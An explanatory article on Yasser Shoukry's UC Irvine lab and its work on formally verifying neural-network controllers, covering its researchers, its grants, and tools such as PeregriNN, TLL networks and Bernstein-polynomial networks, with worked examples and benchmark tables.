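# Yasser Shoukry's Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems Lab: its people, tools and influence

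## What is the lab, who has worked in it, and who has funded it?

The Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems Lab is a research group in the Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science at the University of California, Irvine. Its director, Yasser Shoukry, is a professor in that department. A cyber-physical system is a physical machine or process that software controls, such as a drone or a self-driving car. The lab focuses on systems in which a neural network makes some of the control decisions. It develops algorithms meant to prove, before the machine moves, that the network will not steer it into danger.

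In UC Irvine's *Shoukry’s Research on Safe Cyberphysical Systems Earns IEEE Early Career Award* (2021), Shoukry said his research looks for mathematical techniques "to check that these neural networks will always make correct (or safe) decisions". He named two obstacles. Neural networks are so complicated that engineers usually treat them as black boxes. The system's behavior also depends on the physics of the machine, so a steering command that is harmless at walking pace can be fatal at highway speed.

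### The verification question

A neural-network controller is a neural network that reads a machine's state or sensors and outputs its control commands. Much of the lab's work concerns ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant to get a number z, and outputs max(0, z). In the notation of Khedr (2023), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, a dissertation from the lab, layer i computes

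y_i = max(0, W_i y_(i−1) + b_i),

where W_i holds the weights and b_i the constants. A unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" when it outputs zero. Once someone fixes which units are on, every max disappears and the whole network reduces to an affine function, that is, a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A ReLU network is therefore a continuous function made of flat pieces, with one on/off pattern for each piece.

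Verifying a network f means checking whether f(x) is in a set Y of safe outputs for every x in a set X of possible inputs. For a car, X might contain every state with an obstacle less than ten meters ahead, and Y every command that brakes. An x in X with f(x) outside Y is a counterexample. Khedr assumes X and Y are polytopes (regions with flat faces) and allows extra convex constraints that link input and output, so which commands count as unsafe can depend on, for example, the current speed.

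Testing cannot prove that a property holds at every point in X, because X usually contains infinitely many points. Formal verification either proves the property for all of them or produces a counterexample. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time.

Bound propagation, which computes guaranteed ranges layer by layer, is sound but incomplete, as a small example shows. Let f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x, with x between −1 and 2, and suppose any output up to 2.5 is safe. Every output is safe, since f never exceeds 2. Bound propagation finds that the first unit lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 3. That range is correct but too wide to prove that the output stays within 2.5. Khedr explains that simple interval arithmetic ignores the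 fact that the units cannot all reach their extremes at the same time.

Checking each on/off pattern settles the case. When only the first unit is on, f(x) = x and the maximum is 2. When only the second is on, f(x) = −x and the maximum is 1. When both are off, x and the output must be 0. No x turns both on.

A network of n units can have up to 2^n patterns, which is more than 10^90 for 300 units. Many patterns match no real input, and a good verifier rules out large groups of them at once. Even so, verification is NP-hard, as Shoukry notes in *CAREER*, a 2024 grant poster, which means that no known method solves every instance in time polynomial in the size of the network. In response, the lab has built faster search procedures for ordinary ReLU networks, chiefly a verifier called PeregriNN. It has also looked for networks whose structure makes the proof quick, such as two-level lattice (TLL)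 networks and the polynomial-based DeepBern-Nets.

### From Maryland to Irvine

Shoukry studied at Ain Shams University in Cairo and earned a doctorate at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2015, with a dissertation on attacks against cyber-physical systems and countermeasures. According to his lab, he was then a joint postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, UCLA and the University of Pennsylvania, working with George Pappas, Sanjit Seshia and Paulo Tabuada. He joined the University of Maryland in August 2017.

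"Resilient" in the lab's name originally meant resilient to attack. On its Maryland home page, the lab said it aimed to make cyber-physical systems "resilient, secure, and privacy-preserving". The lab's *Recent News* from those years lists papers that fit this aim: one on traffic networks under Sybil attack, in which a single attacker poses as many participants, one on teams of robots that must carry out their plans despite denial-of-service attacks, and one on spyware in connected devices.

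The turn to neural networks is visible in December 2018, when a leading conference on hybrid systems accepted "Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems" by Xiaowu Sun, Haitham Khedr and Shoukry, a study of a robot that steers by laser scans. The study built on Shoukry's existing work by using satisfiability modulo convex programming, a technique on which he had published earlier that year. The technique splits a problem into yes-or-no choices, which a logic solver handles, and convex constraints, which an optimizer handles. A ReLU network fits this split because each unit is either on or off, and once those states are fixed, only linear constraints remain.

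Shoukry moved from Maryland to Irvine in 2019. CPS-VO, a website for cyber-physical systems researchers, has two entries for his largest documented project. The *CAREER* page lists it at Maryland from 1 May 2019, and the other entry lists it at Irvine from 1 October.

In 2021 Shoukry won the early-career award that the Technical Committee on Cyber-Physical Systems of the IEEE, the main professional body for electrical engineers, gives to one researcher each year. The committee recognized his "contributions to the theory and design of safe learning-enabled cyberphysical systems". Pramod Khargonekar, UC Irvine's vice chancellor for research, wrote the nomination. He put the verification of neural-network-controlled systems first among Shoukry's achievements, ahead of the work on attack resilience, and counted more than 1,500 citations of Shoukry's work. The selection committee's decision is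 better evidence of Shoukry's standing than the praise in the university's report, because the warmest praise came from colleagues, including Mohammad Al Faruque, who had won the same award in 2018 and later wrote papers with Shoukry.

The lab has continued to do some work on security. *RampoNN* (Tsujio, Al Faruque and Shoukry, 2025) looks for flaws in ordinary control code that lead to physical harm some time later. A program with k branches that runs for H steps can take k^H different paths, far too many to simulate. RampoNN models the machine's physics with a DeepBern-Net, uses provable bounds to discard groups of paths that must be safe, and searches the rest for failures. In one trial on a car engine, it took about 40 seconds to show that a one-line speed controller could let the car exceed its speed limit. After the developer added a branch that cut the throttle above a set speed, RampoNN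 found a new failure in the switch between the two branches. Its analysis of a third version took 17 minutes and found no vulnerability.

### The people

Khedr earned a bachelor's degree at Ain Shams in 2016 and a doctorate at Irvine in 2023, where Shoukry chaired the dissertation committee. Khedr was first author of the papers on PeregriNN and DeepBern-Nets, the second written with Shoukry. The two also wrote CertiFair, which verifies a network's fairness by looking for two similar people whom the network would classify differently. Because this property involves pairs of inputs, the method joins two copies of the network into one and verifies the combined network.

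Wael Fatnassi came to Irvine with a master's degree from the University of Idaho, worked as a research and teaching assistant from 2019 to 2024, and received a doctorate in 2024, again with Shoukry as chair. The dissertation, *Formal Verification of AI-Controlled Cyber-Physical Systems Using Polynomial Approximations* (Fatnassi, 2024), takes an algebraic approach. Its first half is about solving systems of polynomial inequalities, which arise throughout control design. One of its tools uses Bernstein polynomials, which are written in a basis whose coefficients directly bound their values on an interval. The second half uses the same polynomials to bound ReLU networks in a tool called BERN-NN, which Fatnassi and Khedr built with Shoukry and Valen Yamamoto. Yamamoto was an undergraduate and won the student research competition of SIGBED, the embedded-systems group of the Association for Computing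 Machinery.

The papers describe the others' work more clearly than their jobs. Sun was first author of the 2019 robot study. Sun and Shoukry then moved from checking a finished controller to training one that is correct from the start. Shoukry's *CAREER* poster outlines a procedure that works out which piecewise-affine functions satisfy the specification, trains the network in the usual way, then moves its weights to the nearest point in that family. Khedr thanks Sun as a co-author and collaborator.

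James Ferlez co-wrote several of the papers on TLL networks. He and Shoukry wrote *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020), and Khedr joined them to write *Fast BATLLNN* (2021), which presents a verifier only for TLL networks. Ferlez also co-wrote the PeregriNN paper. Khedr thanks Ferlez as a collaborator, and Fatnassi thanks him as a colleague at the lab; neither describes him as a student. Ulices Santa Cruz, whom Fatnassi also thanks as a colleague, led a paper with Ferlez and Shoukry on repairing unsafe TLL controllers by convex optimization.

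Where people went after leaving the lab is harder to document. Debbie Tsai finished a master's thesis at Maryland in June 2018 and was due to join Microsoft, and Fatnassi was an intern at HRL Laboratories in the winter of 2024. The most recent papers have newer authors. Kohei Tsujio led RampoNN, and *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) extended the work on DeepBern-Nets. Nobody from the earlier group is an author of either paper, but this is weak evidence about whether they still work on verification elsewhere.

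### The money and what it was for

The grants follow the same path as the papers, from security to verification.

| Sponsor | Project | Date | Partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northrop Grumman | Attack-Resilient Law-Enforcement Drones | January 2018, one year | P. S. Krishnaprasad, Maryland |
| National Science Foundation (NSF) | Resilient-by-Cognition Cyber-Physical Systems | September 2018, three years | P. S. Krishnaprasad, Maryland |
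| Northrop Grumman | Security and Networking Co-Design for Industrial IoT | probably February 2019, one year | Nuno Martins, Maryland |
| NSF | CAREER: Decision Procedures for High-Assurance, AI-Controlled, Cyber-Physical Systems | May 2019 to April 2024 | none |

The CAREER award was announced in February 2019, although the lab's news page lists it under February 2018. University of Maryland's *Shoukry Wins NSF CAREER Award* (2019) appeared on 12 February 2019, and the lab's page places the award above entries from December 2018. The Northrop Grumman grant with Martins is also listed under "Feb 2018", so it most likely belongs to 2019 too. The lab also had a project on socially responsible smart cities with Min Kyung Lee of Carnegie Mellon University.

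CAREER awards are the NSF's grants for promising junior faculty, and this one supported the lab's central line of work for five years. The single project has two award numbers, 1845194 at Maryland and 2002405 at Irvine. Its title includes "assured autonomy", a term that matters to funders of this kind of research. It describes a machine that acts by itself and comes with evidence, ideally a proof, that it will meet its requirements. Shoukry writes on his summary slide for the grant that this is needed because controllers learned from data, including neural networks, "lack safety and reliability guarantees".

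The project's tools were meant to analyze the software and the physical machine together, identify the environments in which a system is sure to work, and predict failures as they develop. The project also aimed to find a way to assign blame after an accident. The plan was to use drones and self-driving cars as test beds. The grant also paid for teaching and school outreach.

Shoukry has publicly justified the work in terms of trust. In 2019 he called the safety of AI-controlled systems "still an under-studied problem" and pointed to failures that had killed people. In 2021 he cited polls in which more than 75% of Americans were too afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle and 64% were afraid to share the road with one. He warned that such fears could permanently keep the technology out of use. Regulators or manufacturers could use a proof of safety, even though it might not reassure nervous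 passengers.

Since the CAREER award ended, Albool and Shoukry have acknowledged a newer NSF grant, CNS 2504809, and the UCI ProperAI Institute. The institute draws on a gift from Susan and Henry Samueli, which UC Irvine (2023) valued at $50 million. The gift covers three institutes for the whole engineering school, so its size doesn't indicate the lab's budget. Shoukry is on the core team of the institute concerned with society, according to UC Irvine's *Samueli School's Engineering+ Society Institute to Focus on AI*. The UC Noyce Initiative (UCNI), a research funder within the University of California, also lists Shoukry as an awardee in its *2023-24 Annual Impact Report*.

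### When the model differs from the machine

The plan to study blame was based on a limit of formal verification. Shoukry warns in his *CAREER* slides that a formally verified system may still fail because the model used in the proof differs from the real system. For example, even if the proof is flawless, a car can crash if its tires grip less well than the equations assumed. The poster adds that many AI systems have no agreed, precise definition of correct behavior. This is a problem because a verifier can only check the property it is given.

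Tsujio and colleagues partly address the mismatch by adding an error term to their learned model of the physics and requiring the bounds to hold for any error up to a fixed size. This helps only if the actual error stays within that size, and their method takes the size as given.

Albool and Shoukry studied HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with 17 state variables, controlled by a small Bernstein network. The robot fell in 8 of 50 runs. For five of those falls, they computed sets of earlier states from which a fall was certain and other sets from which it was impossible. These guarantees hold only for a linearized model of the robot's motion, not for the simulator or a physical robot. They expect the gap between the model and the simulator to widen over longer horizons, partly because the dynamics change whenever a foot touches the ground.

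In a second study, they trained a Bernstein network to imitate the last part of TinyBERT, a small language model that classified sentences as positive or negative. They then swapped single words in the sentences and proved that 6,320 of 6,321 substitutions left the imitation's classification unchanged. TinyBERT's own classification stayed the same for all 6,321. Despite this close match, they still describe TinyBERT as unchecked.

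## How does the lab prove that a neural network behaves safely?

The lab began by verifying ordinary ReLU networks, and the difficulty of doing so helps explain why it later redesigned the networks. Its first study covered a whole robot, including its sensor and motion.

### A robot that steers by LiDAR

A LiDAR scanner sends out laser beams and measures how far each one travels before it hits something. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, considered a robot that moves on a flat floor among obstacles with straight edges. A ReLU network turns the scanner's readings into a command u, and the robot's state x (its position and, for example, its speed) changes at each time step according to

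x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t),

where A and B are fixed matrices. The aim was to find starting states from which the robot never hits anything.

The proof has to cover the full loop from position to readings to command and back to position, not just the network, because each command changes what the scanner measures next. The step from position to readings is hard to handle because a small move can shift a beam from one wall to another and make its reading jump.

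Sun and colleagues dealt with the jumps by dividing the floor into regions in which each beam always hits the same edge. Suppose a beam points east and a wall stands 10 meters east of the origin. From position (p₁, p₂), the reading is 10 − p₁, an affine function of position. If the wall ends at p₂ = 3 and the next wall stands 15 meters east of the origin, a robot just north of p₂ = 3 gets a reading of 15 − p₁. The line running west from the wall's corner is therefore a boundary between two regions. The algorithm draws such a line from every corner in the direction opposite each beam, stopping where it meets an obstacle. These lines and the obstacle edges enclose the regions.

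The next step was to build a finite-state model, a graph whose nodes stand for sets of robot states. Each node combines one floor region with a small range of every remaining state variable. An arrow from one node to another means the robot might get from some state in the first to some state in the second in one time step. The algorithm starts with arrows between all pairs of nodes and deletes those it can prove impossible. To save work, it first tests large blocks of floor, which it draws using only a few of the beams. If the robot cannot reach a block in one step, it cannot reach any region inside it.

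Each test uses satisfiability modulo convex programming. Within a region the readings are affine and the motion is linear, so only the network's units make the problem hard. A logic solver picks an on/off pattern for all the units, and a convex solver checks whether any robot state fits it. If none does, the convex solver returns a minimal set of constraints that contradict each other, and the logic solver then skips every pattern with the same contradiction. In a network of 32 units, a contradiction that involves only two of them rules out 2^30 patterns, more than a billion.

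Finally, the algorithm marks the nodes that contain obstacles as unsafe. It then marks every node with an arrow to an unsafe node, and repeats this step until it finds no more. All the states in the remaining nodes are safe. The result is conservative, because the algorithm marks a whole node as unsafe even if only one of its states is.

Most on/off patterns are impossible. In one region, only 11 of a 32-unit network's about 4.3 billion patterns were possible. Sun and colleagues therefore collected the contradictions for each region in advance and reused them in the arrow tests. They stopped any test that ran for an hour.

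| Hidden layers | Units | Possible patterns in one region | Time to collect contradictions | Arrow test with them | Arrow test without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 68 | 43 s | 7.2 s | timeout |
| 2 | 22 | 3 | 1.3 s | 0.1 s | 16 s |
| 2 | 102 | 58 | 293 s | 11 s | timeout |
| 2 | 182 | 152 | 12,533 s | 194 s | timeout |
| 3 | 32 | 5 | 5.7 s | 0.4 s | 389 s |
| 3 | 62 | 45 | 12,620 s | 59 s | timeout |

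The arrow tests became fast, but much of the computing time moved to the preparation, which grew steeply with network depth. Preparation took three and a half hours for a network with 62 units in three hidden layers, and the algorithm has to repeat it for every region. Dividing a floor with 12 corners for a scanner with 298 beams took 87 seconds but produced 142,487 regions. For a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, preparation took between 54 and 216 seconds in each of eight regions. At 100 seconds per region, the full floor would take more than five months on one machine, although small regions tend to have fewer patterns and may go faster. The experiments timed each stage separately and did not produce a complete safe set for any floor.

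The guarantee assumes a rather idealized robot. Its motion must be linear, or become linear after a change of variables. The map must be exact, and the scanner must always face the same way, as it would on a drone that does not turn. Khedr, who included the study in his dissertation, notes that the study also assumes a noiseless scanner, though he says the method could handle bounded noise. He warns that the solver's floating-point arithmetic may introduce rounding errors, which the study does not analyze. The definition of safety covers only the time steps, so a fast robot could clip a corner between them.

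### PeregriNN: a better order of search

PeregriNN analyzes only the network, with no model of a machine. It takes a ReLU network, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs. Like the robot study, it searches over the on/off patterns of the network's units, but it fixes the units one at a time and tries to reach a conclusion before fixing them all.

To do this, it needs a simpler stand-in for the units it has not fixed yet. Khedr describes the usual one, the triangular relaxation. Suppose bound propagation has shown that a unit's weighted sum z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. The output y = max(0, z) then satisfies

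y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the true outputs along with some false ones. In the first unit of the earlier example, f(x) = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), z = x lies between −1 and 2, so the upper line is y = 2(x + 1)/3. At x = 0.5 the true output is 0.5, but the triangle allows anything from 0.5 to 1.

The relaxation is still much tighter than simple intervals. For the second unit the upper line is y ≤ (2 − x)/3, and adding the two lines gives f(x) ≤ (x + 4)/3, which is at most 2. This proves the output stays within 2.5, which interval arithmetic could not do. But at x = 0 the relaxation allows an output of 4/3 when the true value is 0. In a deep network such errors feed into the next layer and can grow.

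In *PEREGRINN*, Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) use a convex solver to look for an unsafe output that is consistent with the units fixed so far and with the relaxation of the others. If there is none, no real input with those fixed settings can produce an unsafe output, so the search goes back and flips one of the settings. If the solver finds one, it may correspond to a real input or may exist only because the relaxation is loose. The search then fixes another unit. Fixing it on adds the constraints y = z and z ≥ 0, while fixing it off adds y = 0 and z ≤ 0. The search ends when it finds a real counterexample or has covered every on/off pattern.

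PeregriNN also uses symbolic interval analysis, a form of bound propagation that carries linear expressions of the inputs through the network instead of plain numbers. This often shows that a unit must be on, or must be off, without any search. It works best when the early layers are already fixed, so PeregriNN goes through the layers in order from the input.

How long the search takes depends heavily on which unit it fixes next. Other verifiers of this kind used the convex solver only to find out whether a solution exists. PeregriNN also uses it to find the units that cause the most trouble, by means of a quantity called slack:

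s = y − z.

For the unit above at x = 0.5, the true output has slack 0, and the largest output in the triangle has slack 0.5. At x = −0.5, the true output of 0 has slack 0.5, and the largest allowed output, 1/3, has slack of about 0.83. For any given input, the true output has the least slack, so minimizing slack pulls each unit toward its real behavior. Khedr and colleagues omit the triangle's upper line from the linear program they write out, and rely on the slack penalty to keep y low.

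The full penalty adds up the slack of every unit j in every layer i, with a weight q_i for each layer:

minimize Σ_i q_i Σ_j s_ij.

A penalty of this type tends to produce solutions in which many of the slacks are exactly zero, so fewer units remain undecided. The weights determine where the remaining slack ends up. In theory, suitable weights can guarantee that the earliest unfixed layer has the most slack, but they are often large enough to make the solver numerically unstable. PeregriNN instead uses q_i = 10⁻⁷ × 1000^i. Slack in layer 2 is then penalized a thousand times as heavily as the same amount in layer 1, so the solver pushes it toward the input, where the search will fix its next unit. Among the units in that layer whose outputs do not match their inputs, PeregriNN picks the one with the most slack. It must skip units that already behave correctly, because a unit that is correctly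 off can also have slack.

It also runs the network on random points from the input set, which takes much less computation. A single unsafe output immediately proves that the network is unsafe.

Khedr reports a test on three networks that read handwritten digits, with 512, 1,024 and 1,536 ReLU units. The test used 50 images and two limits on how far each pixel could change (0.02 and 0.05), which makes 300 cases. In each case, the verifier had to prove that no permitted change would alter the network's answer, or find one that would. Each verifier ran on a single processor core with ten minutes per case.

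| Verifier | Cases settled out of 300 |
|---|---|
| PeregriNN | 190 |
| nnenum | 172 |
| Venus | 159 |
| Neurify | 149 |
| Marabou | 125 |

PeregriNN was also faster on average, by a factor of 1.15 over nnenum and 1.65 over Marabou. Its advantage came from the harder cases. Neurify solved far more cases than any other tool when the time limit was very short, and PeregriNN overtook it only after about 150 cases. The totals may understate nnenum's performance, because Khedr and his co-authors switched off its built-in search for adversarial examples, which may have caused it to miss some unsafe cases.

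They also tested PeregriNN with its new features removed one at a time, on the 200 cases left after excluding the larger networks with the larger pixel changes. The slack penalty made the biggest difference. Even with equal weights, it clearly beat a solver that only checked whether a solution existed, and the layer weights improved on that for time limits above about 1.2 seconds. Reversing the weights, so that slack moved toward the output, made the results worse. The rule for choosing the next unit mattered much less. Over the whole set, picking the unit with the most slack took 686 fewer calls to the convex solver than picking at random, and only 178 fewer than picking the unit with the least slack.

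PeregriNN's guarantee covers only the neural network, so it needs no assumptions about a machine. To show that a robot stays safe over time, someone must combine the network analysis with a model of the robot's motion, as the LiDAR study did. PeregriNN's optimizer uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so Khedr's warning about rounding is relevant here too. PeregriNN led the comparison but left 110 of the 300 cases unsettled, on networks with at most 1,536 units.

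### Training a controller that is safe from the start

A verifier can reject a bad controller after training but does not produce a better one. *Provably Correct Training of Neural Network Controllers Using Reachability Analysis* (Sun and Shoukry, 2021) instead identifies which controllers are safe before training any network.

On each affine piece of a ReLU network, the command is u = Kx + b for some matrix K and vector b. Sun and Shoukry divided both the possible robot states and the possible values of K and b into boxes. Each box of K and b values represents a family of controllers. For each pair of a state box and a controller family, a reachability tool computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the robot could be in one step later.

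A one-dimensional example shows how this sorts the families. A cart moves according to x(t+1) = x(t) + u, starting between x = 8 and x = 9, with an obstacle beyond x = 10. If K is between −0.2 and −0.1 and b is between 0 and 1, the next position is between 6.4 and 9.1, so the cart does not hit the obstacle and this family passes the check. If K is between 0 and 0.1 instead, the next position can be as high as 10.9, so that family fails.

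A cart that avoids the obstacle for one step might still land somewhere from which a crash is inevitable. The algorithm therefore works backward from the obstacles, much as in the LiDAR study, but with a different rule. The LiDAR robot already had its network, so a node counted as unsafe if even one possible move from it led into danger. Here the controller has not yet been chosen, so a state box is unsafe only if every family might lead from it into an unsafe box. Each remaining box has at least one family that always keeps the cart within the safe boxes.

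Sun and Shoukry then trained a small network for each safe box, either by imitating an expert controller or by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). They favored examples that fit the chosen family, but training alone cannot ensure that the network will belong to it. A projection step therefore moves the weights into the family while changing the commands as little as possible.

The projection changes only the output layer. The boundaries between the affine pieces depend on the hidden layers, so they stay where they are, and K and b on each piece are affine functions of the output weights. Let h_j(x) be the output of hidden unit j, and let ΔW_ij and Δb_i be the changes in the output weights and constants. The projection minimizes the largest value of

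Σ_i Σ_j |ΔW_ij| h_j(x) + Σ_i |Δb_i|

over the corners of the pieces inside the box, while requiring every piece to belong to the family. This quantity is an upper limit on how much any command can change, and minimizing it is a linear program, which solvers handle efficiently. In the cart example, suppose the network has one hidden unit with output x, and training gives it an output weight of −0.05. The nearest weight in the safe family is −0.1. The projection moves the weight there, which changes the command by at most 0.05 × 9 = 0.45.

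Fixed switches then join the small networks into one controller, so that only the network for the robot's current box affects the command. Because the switches use step functions and multiplication, the combined controller is no longer a plain ReLU network of the kind PeregriNN accepts.

The method guarantees safety whenever the robot starts in a safe box, regardless of how well the training went, but not that the robot reaches its goal. For that, each small network must move the robot into boxes closer to the goal, and someone has to check this after training. If one network fails, it can be retrained without touching the others. Sun and Shoukry's conclusion that their method removes the need for verification after training is true only of safety.

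In simulation, they trained controllers for a wheeled robot described by its position and heading. One floor plan had 552 state boxes and 160 controller families, and each small network had four hidden units. Working out the safe families took a little over two minutes, collecting the training data about six, and training and projection about eight. They also trained standard networks on the same data, with up to three hidden layers of 128 units, and for each one they found starting points that led to a crash. From the same points, the projected controllers avoided the obstacles. Imitating a safe expert is therefore not enough to guarantee safety. The test does not measure how often standard networks crash, because they deliberately searched for starting points where those networks failed.

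They also ran the method on PiCar, a small robotic car, which drove several laps of a track without leaving it. The proof for PiCar assumes that the error in the motion equations stays below a fixed limit. The controller also needs the car's state, which came from a motion-capture system around the track. Using motion capture avoided the sensing problem that took up so much of the LiDAR study.

The number of boxes limits the method. Sun and Shoukry say the running time grows linearly with the number of state boxes, but in their measurements the time for the slowest step, building the graph, grew faster than that. When they doubled the boxes from 552 to 1,104, it rose about fourfold, from 82 to 333 seconds. Adding state variables increases the time even more. On a simple linear test system, going from two variables to ten raised the number of boxes from 69 to 17,664 and the time to build the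 graph from under a second to 2.7 hours. The number of boxes doubled with each added variable. At that rate, a robot with 17 variables, as many as HalfCheetah has, would need about 2.3 million boxes.

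## Can a network be designed so that it is quick to verify?

PeregriNN accepts any trained ReLU network and uses its running time to find which on/off patterns matter. The lab has tried two network designs to reduce this work. TLL networks keep the ReLU units but arrange them so that the affine pieces can be read directly from the weights. DeepBern-Nets replace the ReLU with polynomials whose coefficients bound their values.

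### A maximum of minimums

A TLL network with one output computes

f(x) = max over j = 1, …, M of [ min over i in S_j of (w_i·x + b_i) ].

The first layer computes N affine functions of the input. Each of M sets S_j contains some of these functions. The network finds the smallest value in each set and outputs the largest of these M minimums. ReLU units can compute the minimums and maximums because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a) and min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b). A network with several outputs has one such block per output.

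Ferlez and Shoukry introduced the architecture in AReN, a 2020 method for deciding how large a ReLU network must be to act as a certain kind of controller. The max-min formula comes from older work on piecewise-linear functions. It can express any continuous function made of affine pieces, so a TLL network can represent anything an ordinary ReLU network can. In a TLL network, the affine function on each piece is one row of the first layer, whereas in an ordinary deep network it results from multiplying many layers of weights.

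An example is f(x) = max{min(x, 2 − x), 0.5} for x between 0 and 2. The first set contains x and 2 − x, and the second contains only the constant 0.5. The graph is flat at 0.5 until x = 0.5, rises to a peak of 1 at x = 1, falls back to 0.5 at x = 1.5, and stays flat after that.

To prove that f ≤ 1.2, suppose f exceeds 1.2 at some x. Then the minimum of at least one set exceeds 1.2, so every function in that set does. For the first set, this requires x > 1.2 and 2 − x > 1.2, but the second inequality means x < 0.8. For the second set, it requires 0.5 > 1.2. Neither case is possible, so the bound holds. Each set gives a short list of linear inequalities, which a linear-programming solver can check separately.

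Proving that f ≥ 0.4 is harder in general. The output falls below 0.4 only if every set contains a function that is below 0.4, so a verifier would have to consider every way of picking one function from each set. Here there are two picks, and both fail because 0.5 is not below 0.4. With 64 sets of two functions each, there would be 2^64 picks.

Geometry rules out most of them. The function x crosses 0.4 at x = 0.4, and 2 − x crosses it at x = 1.6. These two points divide the interval into three regions, and the same functions are below 0.4 throughout each region: only x on the left, none in the middle, and only 2 − x on the right. The constant from the second set is not below 0.4 in any region, so f never drops below 0.4.

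With more inputs, the crossing points become hyperplanes, flat surfaces with one dimension fewer than the input space. N hyperplanes cut n-dimensional space into at most

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, n)

regions, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. For 64 functions of two inputs, that is 2,081 regions to visit.

### The polynomial-time theorem

In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry prove a result for any polytope of safe outputs, not just for upper and lower limits. For a fixed number of inputs n, a fixed number of outputs m, and fixed polytopes of permitted inputs and safe outputs, an algorithm can decide in time polynomial in N and M whether a TLL network sends every permitted input to a safe output. Since the number of neurons is polynomial in N and M, the time is also polynomial in the number of neurons.

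The proof consists of an algorithm. It draws a hyperplane wherever two of the affine functions are equal, which in the example means the points 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Between these points the order of the functions is fixed, so the network reduces to a single one of them: 0.5, then x, then 2 − x, then 0.5 again. The algorithm visits each region and solves one linear program for each face of the safe set. The worst-case running time is proportional to

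m^(n+2) · n · M · N^(2n+3) / n!,

multiplied by the number of those faces and by the cost of a linear program. Ferlez and Shoukry prove a similar theorem for ordinary ReLU networks with one hidden layer.

The condition that n stays fixed matters a great deal because n is in the exponent. Doubling N multiplies the factor N^(2n+3) by 128 with two inputs, and by about 137 billion with 17 inputs, as in HalfCheetah. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the exponent would be 1,571. The theorem is therefore encouraging for controllers that read a few state variables, but of little use for those that read camera images. It is also compatible with the NP-hardness of verification, since the standard hardness proof turns logic puzzles into networks with one input per logical variable, and harder puzzles need more inputs.

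The theorem also measures difficulty against the size of the network, and a TLL network may have to be very large. In some deep networks, the number of distinct affine functions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and a TLL version would need a separate row for each function. Ferlez and Shoukry acknowledge this, but add that the form can also save space because it stores an affine function once even if the function applies in many separate regions.

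### Fast BATLLNN and its tests

*Fast BATLLNN* gains speed by limiting the kinds of properties its verifier can check. The set of permitted inputs can still be any polytope, but the set of safe outputs must be a box, with a separate lower and upper limit for each output. For example, the verifier can check that each of a drone's motors stays between two speeds, but it can't directly check that the left motor always turns faster than the right, because that condition links two outputs.

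With a box, every question splits into upper and lower bounds like those in the example. Checking the upper bounds takes on the order of M·N linear programs, regardless of the number of inputs. The exponential dependence on n comes only from the lower bounds, where the main factor is N^(n+3) instead of the theorem's N^(2n+3). To list the regions, the program starts in one and crosses one hyperplane at a time. It divides each new layer of regions among the processor cores and discards finished layers to save memory.

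Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry compared it with three general verifiers on 240 randomly generated TLL networks, each with two inputs, one output and between 256 and 16,384 neurons. For each network, they tested whether the output stayed above, or below, a random threshold. They chose the thresholds to give a mix of true and false properties. Each run had a limit of 300 seconds.

| Verifier | Settled out of 240 (4 cores) | Fast BATLLNN's average speed-up, 4 cores | Fast BATLLNN's average speed-up, 24 cores |
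|---|---|---|---|
| Fast BATLLNN | 240 | | |
| nnenum | 193 | 960 | 435 |
| PeregriNN | 186 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Alpha-Beta-CROWN | 153 | 1,800 | 1,370 |

Fast BATLLNN settled all 240 problems in 17 seconds. The headline claim that it is more than 400 times faster than its nearest rival comes from the 24-core comparison with nnenum.

The comparison favors Fast BATLLNN in two ways. The general verifiers could not use the max-min structure. Most could not accept it as input either, so the networks had to be flattened into an equivalent form with many useless connections, which Ferlez and colleagues call "highly sub-optimal". The experiment shows convincingly that using the structure saves time, but not that an engineer with a control task would do better to train a TLL network than to train and verify a smaller ordinary network.

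Two further experiments used harder networks. In the first, with N = M = 64, Fast BATLLNN finished every case with up to 30 inputs. These runs cannot have come near the worst case, since 64 hyperplanes can cut 30-dimensional space into more than 6 × 10^18 regions. Ferlez and colleagues suspect that their random generator stops producing harder problems beyond a certain dimension. In the second, with 15 inputs and N up to 512, some cases timed out.

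The TLL form also helps when the network controls a machine. On each region the command is an affine function of the state, so if the machine's motion is linear, its next state is also an affine function of its current state and the same linear programs apply. Ferlez and Shoukry used this to check whether a set of states is forward invariant, meaning that a machine starting in the set is still there one step later. All their random examples failed the check, usually early in the search, so the timings are weak evidence of how long a successful proof takes. The form also suits Safe-by-Repair, Santa Cruz's repair method, because each affine piece has its own weights to adjust.

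### Polynomials that carry their own bounds

The lab's other answer starts from a way of writing polynomials. On an interval from l to u, a polynomial of degree n in Bernstein form is

p(x) = Σ_k c_k · C(n, k) (x − l)^k (u − x)^(n−k) / (u − l)^n, for k = 0, …, n.

The terms that multiply the coefficients c_k are never negative on the interval, and they always add up to 1. So p(x) is a weighted average of its coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest.

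For x between 0 and 1, the true range of x − x² is 0 to 0.25. Naive interval arithmetic bounds x and x² separately, each between 0 and 1, so it bounds their difference between −1 and 1. In Bernstein form, x − x² = 0.5 · 2x(1 − x), with coefficients 0, 0.5 and 0, whose minimum and maximum give bounds of 0 and 0.5.

Splitting the interval tightens the bound. A short averaging procedure computes the coefficients on any part of the interval from those on the whole. On the left half, from 0 to 0.5, the new coefficients are 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which give the range exactly. The right half has the same coefficients in reverse order.

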